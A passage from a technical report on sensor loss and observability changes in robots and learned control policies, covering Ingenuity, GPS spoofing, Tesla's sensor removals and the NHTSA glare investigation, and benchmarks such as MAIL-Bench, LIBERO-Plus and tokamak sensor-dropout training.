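Ingenuity's navigation camera had a more intermittent problem. On Flight 6, in May 2021, several images went missing, and the helicopter pitched and rolled excessively near the end. Engineers changed the software to cope with missing images, and according to NASA (2023) the fix worked well for the next 46 flights. On Flight 53, more images went missing than the new software allowed. A contingency program called LAND_NOW, which responded to a few dozen kinds of trouble, landed the helicopter 74 seconds into a planned 136-second flight.

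The inclinometer failed while Ingenuity was parked, so people could choose the response. The images went missing in flight, when the response had to be automatic because a radio signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. LAND_NOW cut the flight short to save the helicopter, without recovering the lost information. Ingenuity flew again twelve days later.

### Jamming and spoofing

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals that are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Aircraft, ships and drones use these signals, and anyone with a suitable radio transmitter can jam or spoof them. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position.

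Suppose the delivery rover estimates from its wheel turns that it is at door A, where it should leave the parcel, with probability 0.9, and at door B with probability 0.1. It is actually at door A. Its receiver normally reports the correct door with probability 0.99.

If a jammer blocks the receiver, and is equally likely to do so at either door, the reading "no fix" carries no information about the rover's position. The rover still gives door A a probability of 0.9, and delivers the parcel correctly. If a spoofer makes the receiver report door B, the belief formula gives door B a probability of

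0.1 × 0.99 ÷ (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

The rover now assigns a slightly higher probability to the wrong door than it previously did to the right one, and it would have done better with no receiver. The arithmetic is correct, but the observation function describes a receiver that nobody is interfering with.

If the rover's model includes a 5 percent chance that someone is spoofing the receiver to report door B, the same reading gives door B a probability of about 0.65. That might be low enough to make the rover stop and look for a house number. A designer can represent spoofing with a status variable, as for a broken receiver, but has to guess how often it happens and which false positions a spoofer would choose.

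A rover that trusts a spoofed receiver goes to the wrong place, however little or much information the spoofing removes. If the spoofer shifts every reported position 200 metres east, no information is lost, and an operator who learns the offset can subtract it. If the spoofer makes the receiver report the same airport wherever the rover is, all the receiver's position information is lost, as it is with jamming.

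Other sensors can expose a false position. If the receiver reports a jump of 500 metres while the wheels have turned far enough for only five, the rover should reject the reading. But a spoofer could shift the reported position by only a few centimetres for every metre driven, which looks like ordinary wheel slip. A rover that leaves a jammed area gets correct positions again, but one that has accepted a long series of false positions may reject the first correct ones after the spoofing ends, because they disagree with its position estimate.

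### Sensors removed by design

Tesla has left two kinds of sensor out of its newer cars, one of them the radar that its driver-assistance system had used along with eight cameras. In May 2021, Claims Journal (2021) reported that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called one of the last "crutches" on the way to full autonomy. Motor Authority's *Tesla ditches radar, moves to Tesla Vision* dates the same change to mid-February 2022 for the Model S and Model X in that market. Tesla now says the Model 3 and Model Y cars it builds for Europe and the Middle East also rely on cameras instead of radar.

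Tesla announced that it was removing radar from new cars and that some features would be temporarily limited. In the first cars without radar, Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, worked only up to 75 mph and required a longer minimum following distance. Tesla also warned that Smart Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance might be switched off at delivery. The longer following distance makes sense if the software is less certain of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, which radar measures directly.

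In October 2022, Tesla began leaving out the ultrasonic sensors as well. These emit inaudible sound and time its reflection to measure the distance to nearby objects. Stopford, in *Teslas temporarily losing functions with removal of sensors*, reports that the change began with the Model 3 and Model Y, with the Model S and Model X to follow in 2023. Tesla's notice, *Tesla Vision Update*, listed four features that would be limited or inactive for "a short period of time":

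- Park Assist, which warns of surrounding objects below 5 mph
- Autopark, which steers the car into a parking space
- Summon, which moves the car forward or backward from a phone
- Smart Summon

Tesla replaced the ultrasonic readings with an occupancy network, a neural network that estimates from camera images which parts of the surrounding space contain objects. The company said this let its software detect objects at longer range and tell them apart. But the cars already had the cameras, so the improvement came from better use of existing observations. By the same proof as before, the best policy with cameras alone cannot outperform the best one with cameras and ultrasonic sensors.

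Removing a sensor can still make sense if it saves money, or if engineers can build a better system by concentrating on one kind of input. IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022) quotes a statement giving another reason, that roads suit eyes and biological neural networks, and that a general solution to self-driving will therefore require cameras and artificial neural networks. This supports having cameras, but does not show that a car with cameras gains nothing from radar or ultrasound.

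The forum post *Tesla announced today that they are transitioning away from ultrasonic sensors* reproduces Tesla's promise to restore the four features by software update once they performed as well as in cars with the sensors. The evidence that Tesla has done so is incomplete. *Park Assist*, in Tesla's Model S manual, still warns that the feature may be limited or inactive in cars built from about January 2023 until a software update enables it. After the earlier removal of radar, Tesla restored the lost functions slowly and incompletely, according to *Tesla removes ultrasonic sensors and disables parking features*.

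The change took place between production runs. The factory never fitted the sensors to the affected cars, so no car lost them during a journey. A tester could reproduce the change by comparing two environments with different observation functions, without modelling the moment of failure.

### Glare, fog and bare sand

A working sensor can stop providing enough information because of its surroundings. Ingenuity's navigation software estimated the helicopter's velocity by following visual features in images of the ground, and its designers had expected flat, pebbly terrain. By Flight 72, in January 2024, Ingenuity was among steep sand ripples with few visual features. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after takeoff, the software could no longer find enough features to follow. Photographs indicate that the helicopter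 hit the ground with too much sideways speed. Most likely, it then tipped over so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

If the state includes the terrain below the helicopter, this was not an observability change. The camera's observation function had always given similar images for different patches of bare sand, but Ingenuity had not needed to tell them apart before.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating the same problem on public roads in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to pay attention. FSD relies on camera images, which sun glare, fog and dust can degrade. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it introduced software to detect such degradation and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*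 (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When the system detects no vehicle, the road may be clear or the cameras may be failing, and the two can produce similar images. If the car can detect that its cameras may be failing, it can slow down or hand over to the driver. Otherwise it may continue at full speed towards a vehicle hidden by the glare.

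Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is true, the driving software gained information without any new hardware. However, NHTSA did not know in March 2026 which cars had the updated detection software, and its concerns extend to the updated version.

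The investigation began in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million, with six more recent incidents to examine. This stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The Romanian site Playtech, in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, reports that NHTSA then gave Tesla until 12 August to answer a 24-part request. The regulator asked for, among other things, the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" and Tesla's reasons for changing its degraded-camera alert from red to yellow and removing the sound. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

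The contents of "Radar Saves Us" are not public, and NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar can measure distance and relative speed when glare or fog obscures a camera's view, but it also produces misleading reflections. Finding out how removing radar affected safety would require testing otherwise identical cars with and without it in the same glare and fog, and the crash reports don't contain that comparison.

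### Sensors that a robot adjusts itself

A robot may reduce its own sensing to save energy or computing power. In *ReSPEC*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a small rover that does this with a colour camera, a thermal camera and a radar. A neural network detects objects from the combined readings, and a scoring method estimates how much each sensor contributed to a detection. A second program uses these scores and conditions such as light, motion and computing load to choose how often each sensor takes readings and at what resolution.

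The second program learns by trial and error. At each step its reward is

r = α × (change in detection confidence) − β × (power use) − γ × (delay) − δ × (1 if the settings changed, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β, γ and δ are adjustable. The last term discourages constant switching. The program could in principle turn a sensor off, but Liu and colleagues set a minimum of one reading a second. Without occasional readings, the rover might not notice that a sensor had become useful again, such as a colour camera after someone turned on the lights.

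They tested the rover in a laboratory after the program's choices for each situation had stopped changing. The table compares the program with fixed rules for adjusting the sensors and with running every sensor at full rate. Computing load is the percentage of the rover's graphics processor capacity in use, and running every sensor at full rate used all of it.

| Situation | Load, fixed rules | Load, ReSPEC | Accuracy, full rate | Accuracy, fixed rules | Accuracy, ReSPEC |
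|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good light, still target | 4.4% | 1.5% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| dark, still target | 1.5% | 1.5% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| good light, moving target | 100% | 15.4% | 82% | 81% | 77% |
| dark, moving target | 44.7% | 15.4% | 85% | 86% | 80% |
| colour camera blocked | 1.5% | 1.5% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| colour and thermal cameras blocked | 1.5% | 1.5% | 16% | 18% | 18% |

Liu and colleagues report that, compared with the fixed rules, load fell by an average of 29.3 percent and accuracy by 5.3 percent. But averaged over all six rows, load falls from 25.6 to 6.1 percent and accuracy from 79.5 to 76.8 percent. The 29.3 figure matches the percentage-point drop in load for a single scene, the dark one with a moving target.

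Blocking the colour camera hardly mattered, because the thermal camera could still detect the target. Blocking both cameras cut accuracy to below 20 percent even with every sensor at full rate, so changing the settings could not make up for the loss. The radar did not provide enough information for this detector to detect the target reliably.

Extra readings did not always help the detector either. On a public set of night-time street images, it made 8,268 detections with both colour and thermal images, and 8,380 when Liu and colleagues suppressed the colour images. A fixed policy that uses an extra input poorly could produce this result, but the counts do not measure how many detections were correct.

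The rover's adjustments are actions, like turning a camera, so they are not observability changes. The rover also has access to its own settings, so it can avoid mistaking a missing reading for an empty scene. It can still choose poor settings. Liu and colleagues warn that unstable scores could mislead the program, that sensors take time to switch, and that their design does not rule out unsafe gaps in sensing. Because they measured accuracy only after the settings had stabilized, the results do not show how the rover performs just after the lights go out.

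### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Duration | What still supplied information | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity's inclinometer | permanent | the IMU, less accurately | the operators |
| missing images on Flight 53 | temporary | the IMU, the rangefinder and the remaining images | the helicopter's contingency program |
| bare sand on Flight 72 | temporary | the IMU, the rangefinder and a few visual features | the operators, but only afterwards |
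| Tesla's radar | permanent in the affected cars | cameras | Tesla and its customers |
| Tesla's ultrasonic sensors | permanent in the affected cars | cameras | Tesla and its customers |
| glare, fog and dust | temporary | degraded camera images | often neither the car nor the driver until just before impact |
| ReSPEC's reduced sensing | temporary | the same sensors at lower rates or resolutions | the rover |

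All seven losses were partial, in that the machine still had some information related to what it had lost. Four were temporary. A test that completely and permanently deletes a sensor mid-run would not closely match any of them.

Only the crashes in glare, fog and dust clearly involved a silent loss, but one in seven is not an estimate of how common silent losses are, because people are more likely to report a loss if a machine detects it or an accident exposes it. A car that drives through fog with a degraded camera and meets no obstacle leaves little trace. Even some crashes may be missing from the record, since NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

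Whether a loss was announced can also differ between a machine's operators and its software. Ingenuity's operators knew that the inclinometer was dead, but its navigation algorithms received substitute readings with nothing to distinguish them from real ones. This was safe because the engineers had checked the substitute. In the Tesla crashes, the car itself had to detect the loss and then alert the driver in time, and either step could fail.

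Gains were rarer than losses. Most gains restored information the machine had received before, as when ReSPEC speeds up a camera it had slowed down. Tesla's photon-counting technique may be the exception. None of the machines had to interpret a kind of sensor that its software had never used.

When machines coped well, people had usually prepared for the loss. NASA had a substitute for the inclinometer before the helicopter landed on Mars, and Tesla limited some features until its camera software was ready. Both approaches require someone to know which sensor will be missing. Another approach is to train a policy on incomplete observations from the start. Researchers have done this with a controller for a tokamak, an experimental fusion device, and the controller works when diagnostics are missing.

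## What learned policies do when a sensor disappears or appears

A learned policy is usually a neural network with a fixed number of inputs. Training gives the network a set of weights for each input, and the network needs a value for every input to produce an action. If a sensor breaks, a programmer has to choose what values to supply in place of its readings. A POMDP can include "no fix" among its observations, but a network that takes only two coordinates has no input for it.

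### Filling a missing input

Suppose the rover has learned to slow down when its motors get hot, following the rule

speed = 2 − 0.02 × temperature

in metres per second and degrees Celsius. The motors usually run at 40 °C, so the usual speed is 1.2. On a long climb, the thermometer fails just after reading 65 °C. The motors go on heating to 70 °C, where the rule should give 0.6.

| What replaces the reading | Resulting speed | Consequence |
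|---|---|---|
| zero | 2.0 | the rover drives as if its motors were freezing |
| the average reading, 40 | 1.2 | it drives at its usual speed |
| the last reading, 65 | 0.7 | it is nearly right, but the error grows as the motors heat up |
| zero, plus a flag for "missing" | 0.8 | it drives cautiously at any temperature |

The flag is an extra input that equals 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise. The last row uses an assumed trained weight of −1.2 for the flag. A tester who fills the gap with zero would conclude that losing the thermometer is dangerous, while one who repeats the last reading would find almost no effect.

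The effect of replacing a missing reading with zero depends on when the zero is inserted. Many networks first standardize each reading by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A zero inserted after this step has the same effect as the average reading, but a zero inserted before it can become an extreme value.

A constant filler carries no information about the state, so the best possible policy would do equally well with any constant. A trained policy's performance depends on which constant is used, because the policy has learned to treat the number as a temperature. Repeating the last reading preserves some information from before the failure, so it acts as a small memory for a policy that has none.

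Cameras raise the same problem. A programmer can replace a missing image with a black one, but the network may respond as if the room were dark. Many image-processing networks turn parts of an image into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and combine them in weighted averages. Suppose three cameras each get a third of the weight. If one image is black, its tokens still get a third. If the programmer masks those tokens instead, their weight drops to zero and the other two cameras get half each.

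A tester can also send nothing at all. The robot's own software then has to supply a filler, mask the input or stop.

### Robots that lose a camera during a task

*Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when images stop arriving. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The benchmark, MAIL-Bench, has 900 scenes in simulated kitchens and covers 18 tasks, such as closing a fridge and turning on a tap. The robot has one camera on its wrist and two on its base, which the benchmark calls third-person cameras.

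Each test has four steps:

1. The model attempts a scene with all cameras on. If it fails, the benchmark leaves that scene out of the camera-loss tests.
2. If it succeeds, the benchmark restarts the scene from the same state with the same random seed.
3. After 30, 45 or 60 percent of the time the model took to succeed, the benchmark cuts off the wrist camera, both third-person cameras or all three, and keeps them off.
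4. The benchmark records whether the model still completes the task.

The benchmark signals a camera loss by delivering no image from that camera and setting an availability flag to zero. Jiang and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. With all cameras on, π0.5 solved 362 scenes and GR00T N1.5 solved 405. The table gives the percentage of these scenes that each model still solved after a loss, averaged over the tasks. It also includes versions retrained with MINT, the repair method that Jiang and colleagues propose.

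| Cameras lost, and when | π0.5 | π0.5 with MINT | GR00T N1.5 | GR00T N1.5 with MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrist, at 30% | 16.5 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 45.7 |
| wrist, at 60% | 30.7 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 65.0 |
| third-person, at 30% | 34.0 | 49.7 | 24.7 | 50.4 |
| third-person, at 60% | 47.6 | 57.1 | 40.7 | 59.1 |
| all, at 30% | 3.8 | 11.6 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| all, at 60% | 17.6 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 36.9 |

Losing one wrist camera was worse on average than losing both third-person cameras, but this depended on the task. With all cameras on, π0.5 turned on the tap in 30 scenes. It still did so in all 30 after losing the third-person cameras at 30 percent, but in none after losing the wrist camera. When closing the fridge, it kept 70 percent of its successes without the wrist camera and 9 percent without the third-person cameras.

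The averages for π0.5 are too low because the benchmark counts three tasks as zero even though π0.5 never succeeded at them and so had no success to lose. Excluding those tasks raises the figure for an early loss of the third-person view from 34 to about 41 percent.

The test may also overstate the harm from losing a camera. Both models plan several movements at a time, and when a camera cuts out, the benchmark discards the rest of the plan and makes the model plan again. A model that succeeds in fewer than half the scenes might fail some of them on a second attempt even with all cameras on. A control run that forced a new plan without cutting a camera would measure this, but the benchmark does not include one.

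### How much MINT recovers

MINT includes 30,000 more training steps, in which 60 percent of the examples have all cameras and the rest lack the wrist view, the third-person views or all vision. The network masks the tokens from missing images, so changing the pixels of those images cannot affect its actions.

The second part of MINT predicts the missing images while the robot works. When the wrist camera or all cameras are lost, MINT shifts the last image according to the motion between the last two images. When third-person cameras are lost, it uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from the robot's movements and the wrist view. The world model also predicts the wrist view, so MINT can compare that prediction with the real image. If the two differ too much, or if another check fails, MINT stops using predicted images for the rest of the task. It also stops using the world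 model after 64 control steps, or 3.2 seconds.

Jiang and colleagues separated the effects of the two parts on GR00T N1.5. MAIL-Bench's overall score averages success with all cameras and the nine camera-loss results.

| Version of GR00T N1.5 | Success with all cameras | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| original | 45.0% | 0.246 |
| more training with all cameras, plus predicted images | 53.2% | 0.351 |
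| more training with missing cameras, no predicted images | 54.0% | 0.438 |
| MINT (missing-camera training and predicted images) | 54.4% | 0.462 |

Training with missing cameras helps mainly after a camera is lost. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may also help when every camera works, by making the model less dependent on particular views, but extra training without missing cameras produced nearly the same improvement, from 45.0 to 53.2 percent.

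Predicted images added much less. They helped most clearly when the third-person cameras failed early, raising retained success from 40.5 to 50.4 percent. MINT computes these images from earlier images, the remaining camera and the robot's own movements, so they contain no new information. But the policy has no memory and chooses its actions from current inputs only, so the predictions can give it information from earlier inputs that it would otherwise lack.

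The test conditions closely matched the training. MINT trained on losses of the same camera groups, with lasting losses beginning 30 to 70 percent of the way through a task. The results therefore do not show how it would handle losing one third-person camera while the other kept working. No version of π0.5 received extra training on all cameras, so it is unclear how much of its improvement came from training with missing cameras.

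Jiang and colleagues also ran GR00T N1.5 on a physical robot, the AgiBot G2, after training it on 203 successful human-controlled demonstrations of four tabletop tasks. In ten trials per task and condition, the MINT version outperformed the original under every type of camera loss and did no worse with all cameras on.

### Cameras that move but stay on

A robot can also have trouble when all its cameras work but one of them has moved. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors in a set of simulated robot tasks, including the lighting, the robot's starting pose and the position of the third-person camera. The paper summarizes the results as a drop in success from 95 percent to below 30 percent under "modest perturbations".

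That summary covers both changing the robot's starting pose, which changes the initial state, and moving the camera, which changes the observation function. Moving the camera alone took six of the ten models below 30 percent, including π0, which fell from 94.2 to 15.8 percent, and UniVLA, which fell from 95.2 to 4.3 percent. The other four scored between 57 and 67 percent.

Fei and colleagues rotated the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees. They also made larger changes, moving it up to twice as far away or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. As with the rover's knocked camera, this is a swap rather than a pure sensor loss, because the network still receives an image of the usual size with nothing marked as missing.

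Having a second camera whose setup did not change helped when the third-person camera moved. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a wrist camera, fell from 97.1 to 59.7 percent, while that of a version with only the third-person camera fell from 95.3 to 16.8 percent. In a separate test, Fei and colleagues replaced images with black ones. Success was close to zero when every image was black, but three models still achieved 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent when only the third-person image was black.

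Training on varied views also helped. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes, and it succeeded 92.8 percent of the time with moved cameras, compared with 55.6 percent for the baseline. Both networks could process the new images, but the baseline had not learned to act on them as reliably.

The benchmark had a fault that complicates these comparisons. Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *LA-JEPA* that, in 8,493 of 10,030 test cases, the benchmark's released software had added codes to the robot's written instructions that described how the test had been changed. One instruction to put a can of soup in a basket became "in the basket view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Correcting the text raised the overall success of one policy, Fast-WAM, by 19.3 points, but changed the success of policies built on vision-language models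 by at most 1.4 points. Many of the models that Fei and colleagues tested are built on vision-language models, so the fault is unlikely to explain most of the drops in their success when cameras were moved.

### Training with randomly missing sensors

The tokamak controller shows how to prepare a policy for many possible sensor losses at once. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and the controller adjusts the power supplies of its magnetic coils to give the plasma a chosen shape. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained it in a simulator of DIII-D, a tokamak in the United States. The controller receives readings from 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops, which measure magnetic flux, and any of these 114 channels may be missing. It also receives 32 numbers that are always available, including the coil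 currents and the target shape.

Training uses sensor dropout:

1. At the start of each episode, which lasts at most one simulated second, the program drops each of the 114 channels with probability 0.3. On average, 34 are missing.
2. The program standardizes all the readings and sets the missing ones to zero, so each missing channel has its average value.
3. It divides the remaining readings by 0.7, to keep the typical total signal the same.
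4. The same channels stay missing for the whole episode, while the target shape changes every quarter of a second.
5. The controller gets no flag for missing channels. It has to learn to act well with whatever readings it receives.

Training lasted a million steps, with up to 1,000 steps per episode, so the controller may have encountered little more than a thousand of the 2¹¹⁴ possible combinations of missing channels. To cope with the rest, it has to learn how readings overlap, so that the remaining probes can make up for a missing one.

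### The cost of not knowing which sensors will fail

Sorokin and colleagues compared this controller with one trained for a fixed set of missing channels, the 33 that had been out of service at DIII-D. In simulations with those channels missing and 120 target shapes, the specialized controller's average error was 3.4 cm, and the dropout controller's was 4.1 cm. The 0.7 cm difference comes from not knowing in advance which sensors would fail.

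A controller trained with 10 percent of channels missing had an average error of 5.4 cm. One trained with 50 percent missing averaged 3.9 cm but failed to keep the plasma in its intended configuration for some shapes. Sorokin and colleagues preferred a dropout rate of 30 percent, which was close to the 29 percent of channels missing in the test.

These results do not establish that dropout helped with this particular set of failures. In a separate experiment, a controller trained with no missing channels had an error of 4.0 cm on the same set of 33, slightly lower than the dropout controller's. Sorokin and colleagues do not explain this. They report one training run for each version, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

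Which channels remain can matter as much as how many. With about half the channels left, the dropout controller's error was 5.7 cm when the researchers kept the channels that most influenced its estimate of the plasma's shape, and 8.1 cm when they kept a random selection.

The dropout controller also ran on the real DIII-D. In two plasma discharges, it moved part of the plasma boundary by 5 cm and held the plasma's centre at two positions 2.5 cm apart. Its average shape errors were between 2.6 and 3.4 cm. Engineers checked which sensors were unavailable before each discharge, and those channels stayed masked throughout. No one tested a sensor failure during a discharge, and the specialized controller did not run on the real machine. In another simulator, DIII-D's standard controller had smaller shape errors than the dropout controller, but the standard controller was tuned for those conditions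 and cannot handle missing sensors in the same way.

### Camera dropout when no camera is missing

Dropout can also make a policy less sensitive to changes in the sensors it still has. Clémente and colleagues train their robot policy, La-JEPA, with each camera view missing from about one example in ten, but always keep at least one view. They trained two small versions, one with camera dropout and one without, and kept the data, training schedule, random seed and tests the same.

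On LIBERO-Plus, the success rate was 79.5 percent with camera dropout and 75.5 percent without it. This four-point difference is larger than the full method's 0.4-point variation between training seeds, but Clémente and colleagues ran this comparison with only one seed. Camera dropout had no significant effect on the original, unmodified tasks.

LIBERO-Plus changes cameras and other conditions but does not remove a camera. The improvement therefore suggests that the policy learned to depend less on any one view, but it does not show that the policy can work when a camera fails.

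In an earlier comparison, a policy trained with either camera sometimes missing succeeded in 43.8 percent of trials with moved cameras, while one trained with only the wrist camera sometimes missing succeeded in 11.4 percent. The second policy may have learned to depend on the third-person view, which is the one LIBERO-Plus moves. But the first policy also trained with nearly twice as many missing views, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which camera was missing.

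### Preparing for the worst loss

Random dropout removes unimportant sensors as often as important ones. Suppose a robot with 105 sensors scores zero if it loses one particular sensor and 1,000 points if it loses any other. Its average score after losing a random sensor is still about 990, so a tester who looked only at the average would probably miss the problem.

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, train for the worst case. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

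max over π of (min over u of v(π, u))

where u is the missing input and v(π, u) is the policy's expected total reward without it. Each training episode lacks one input. At first every input is equally likely to be missing, but every 5,000 steps the program estimates how well the policy does without each one. It then makes the most harmful losses more common, by setting their probabilities in proportion to

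1 ÷ (estimated reward − lower bound)

For example, if the robot earns 1,000 points without the first input, 500 without the second and 100 without the third, and the lower bound is zero, then the first is missing in about 8 percent of the next episodes, the second in about 15 percent and the third in about 77 percent. The policy still practices the easier losses sometimes, so it is less likely to forget how to handle them.

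Stahlhofen and colleagues compared this method with uniform random removal on three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker and Ant, which have 11, 17 and 105 inputs. They replaced the missing input with zero and added a flag to identify it. The targeted method gave better worst-case performance on all three robots, averaged over five training runs. The advantage was largest for Ant, where the policy trained with random removal performed extremely badly without its most important input.

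This experiment covers the loss of one input at a time. On a real robot, one sensor may supply several inputs, such as a joint's angle and speed, and all of them would be lost together if the sensor failed. Extending the method to larger losses takes a lot of computation because the program has to test each combination. Ant has 105 inputs, which form 5,460 pairs and 187,460 groups of three.

### Memory and intermittent observations

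Memory can help a policy act when observations are missing. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) adds a memory network to a policy for a simulated robot arm. The network combines each new observation with a summary of earlier ones. It learns partly by reconstructing observations from this summary, which helps the network retain information about the robot and the objects around it.

In the tests, zeros replace the whole observation at random steps, and the policy gets no flag marking the missing data. With half the observations missing, the average gap is two steps, so the robot soon receives new information. This is milder than the permanent camera losses in MAIL-Bench.

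Noronha and Liang tested sliding a plate, pressing a handle and closing a drawer. The table gives the success rate for different proportions of available observations. The state-space model and the LSTM are two kinds of memory network.

| Task and policy | All available | 80% available | 50% available |
|---|---|---|---|
| plate, state-space memory | 95.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| plate, no memory | 46.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
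| handle, state-space memory | 82.0 | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| handle, no memory | 39.3 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| drawer, state-space memory | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| drawer, LSTM memory | 72.1 | 71.5 | 65.8 |
| drawer, no memory | 63.5 | 54.5 | 37.3 |

With half the observations missing, MEMBOT's performance stayed high only on the drawer task, where the arm kept about 91 percent of its peak success with the LSTM. On the plate and handle tasks, it kept less than a tenth with the state-space memory. These results do not support Noronha and Liang's general claim that MEMBOT keeps 65 to 80 percent of its peak performance when half the observations are missing.

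The policies with memory also succeeded more often on the plate and handle tasks when every observation was available, so their higher success with missing observations is not all due to memory of what was missing. On the plate task with 80 percent of observations available, the policy with state-space memory kept 47 percent of its original success, and the one without memory kept 51 percent.

Filling gaps with zeros can damage the memory. Suppose a simple memory averages its old estimate of the plate's position with each new reading. The plate is at 10 and the estimate is correct. A missing reading recorded as zero moves the estimate to 5, and another moves it to 2.5. A flag marking the reading as missing would allow the policy to keep the estimate at 10. MEMBOT could learn to recognise an all-zero observation, but only from examples.

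### Silent and linked failures

None of these tests includes a sensor that silently starts returning plausible but false readings in the middle of a task. In MAIL-Bench, the availability flag changes when a camera is lost. Its software can also freeze an image or turn it black, but the official score excludes these faults. Stahlhofen and colleagues also flag the missing input. MEMBOT has no flag, but a complete row of zeros is easy to distinguish from most real observations.

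The tokamak controller receives no information about which channels are missing, but the engineers need to know so they can replace those readings. If a probe became stuck at a false value during a discharge, its reading would reach the controller uncorrected. Dropout training might make the controller depend less on that probe, but it prepares the controller for average values, not misleading ones. Sorokin and colleagues leave changes during a discharge to future work.

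Independent dropout is also a poor model of failures with a common cause. Suppose ten of the tokamak's probes share a cable. If each channel fails independently with probability 0.3, all ten fail together in about six episodes per million, so a controller trained for a few thousand episodes would probably never encounter a broken cable. MAIL-Bench does remove cameras in groups, but it groups them by view rather than by shared power supply or cable.

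A designer who knows the wiring could drop all the sensors on a cable together during training. To prepare the policy for silent faults, the designer could include frozen and gradually drifting readings as well as missing ones.

### Learning to use a new sensor

A fixed policy cannot use a new sensor, because its network has no weights for the new readings. If the new sensor replaces an old one, a programmer may be able to convert its readings to the old form. A programmer can do this with the corridor robot's cell numbers, but the robot then performs only as well as before. To benefit from the extra detail, it needs a new strategy.

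If the old sensors are still there, a programmer can add an input to the network. Suppose the first layer of the network computes Wx + b, where x is the old readings, W is their weights and b is a constant. With a new reading z, the layer computes

Wx + Vz + b

If the new weights V start at zero, the policy behaves exactly as before. Further training can then adjust V to use the new information. This is a practical version of the argument that a better sensor cannot hurt the best policy, although training may still make the policy worse.

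An old policy can also act as a teacher for a network with different sensors. The robot carries both sets of sensors for a while, and the new network learns to choose the same actions as the old policy from its own readings. A perfect copy would do no better than its teacher, so the network also has to learn from the reward to benefit from the new sensors.

In *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) transfer knowledge of the environment instead of the old actions. The original agent learns a compact representation of its observations and a model of how that representation changes. An agent with new sensors then learns its own representation, while the old model guides its training. This suits an observability change because the environment still behaves the same way. The method made learning faster and more stable, even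 when the observations changed from a list of numbers to images, but the agent still had to train with its new observations.

Extra information during training can also help a policy that will not have it in use. While the tokamak controller trained, a separate network scored its actions using the exact plasma shape, which the real sensors do not measure directly. Training without this information lowered the average reward from 0.415 to 0.375. The controller did not need the scoring network on the real tokamak, so it did not need the exact shape there.

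Restoring sensors can also hurt performance. Sorokin and colleagues found that the controllers trained with 50 or 70 percent of their channels missing did best with fewer than all 114 channels. They suggest that the less important readings acted as noise, since these controllers had not trained with so many channels active at once. A better-trained controller could have ignored the extra readings.

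None of these experiments gave a working policy a new kind of sensor during a task, and they show little about what happens when a familiar sensor returns. MAIL-Bench keeps lost cameras off until the end of the task, and the tokamak's missing channels stay missing for the whole discharge. MINT's training briefly interrupts the images and then restores them, but the benchmark's score does not measure how well the robot uses the restored images.

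## What the gap means for measuring robustness

A robustness score is an average over the changes that a tester tried. If the tester's language for describing changes cannot express a sensor loss, none of the tests includes one, and the score is the same whether or not the agent could handle losing a sensor.

Suppose two rovers each complete 90 percent of their rounds under a large set of generated changes to the roads, the weather and the parcels. Without GPS, one would complete 85 percent and the other 10 percent. The test gives them the same score, and adding more changes of the same kinds would not reveal this difference.

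### Which benchmarks change observations

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents software for testing agents in a grid world, where the task is to craft a pogo stick from raw materials. A tester can change the layout, the objects, the crafting recipes, the actions, the dynamics and the costs. The sensors belong to the agent, and the formal description of the environment has no observation function. A separate module converts the state into a local view or a set of distances. A tester could edit that module to remove a sensor, but none of the six kinds of change listed above does so.

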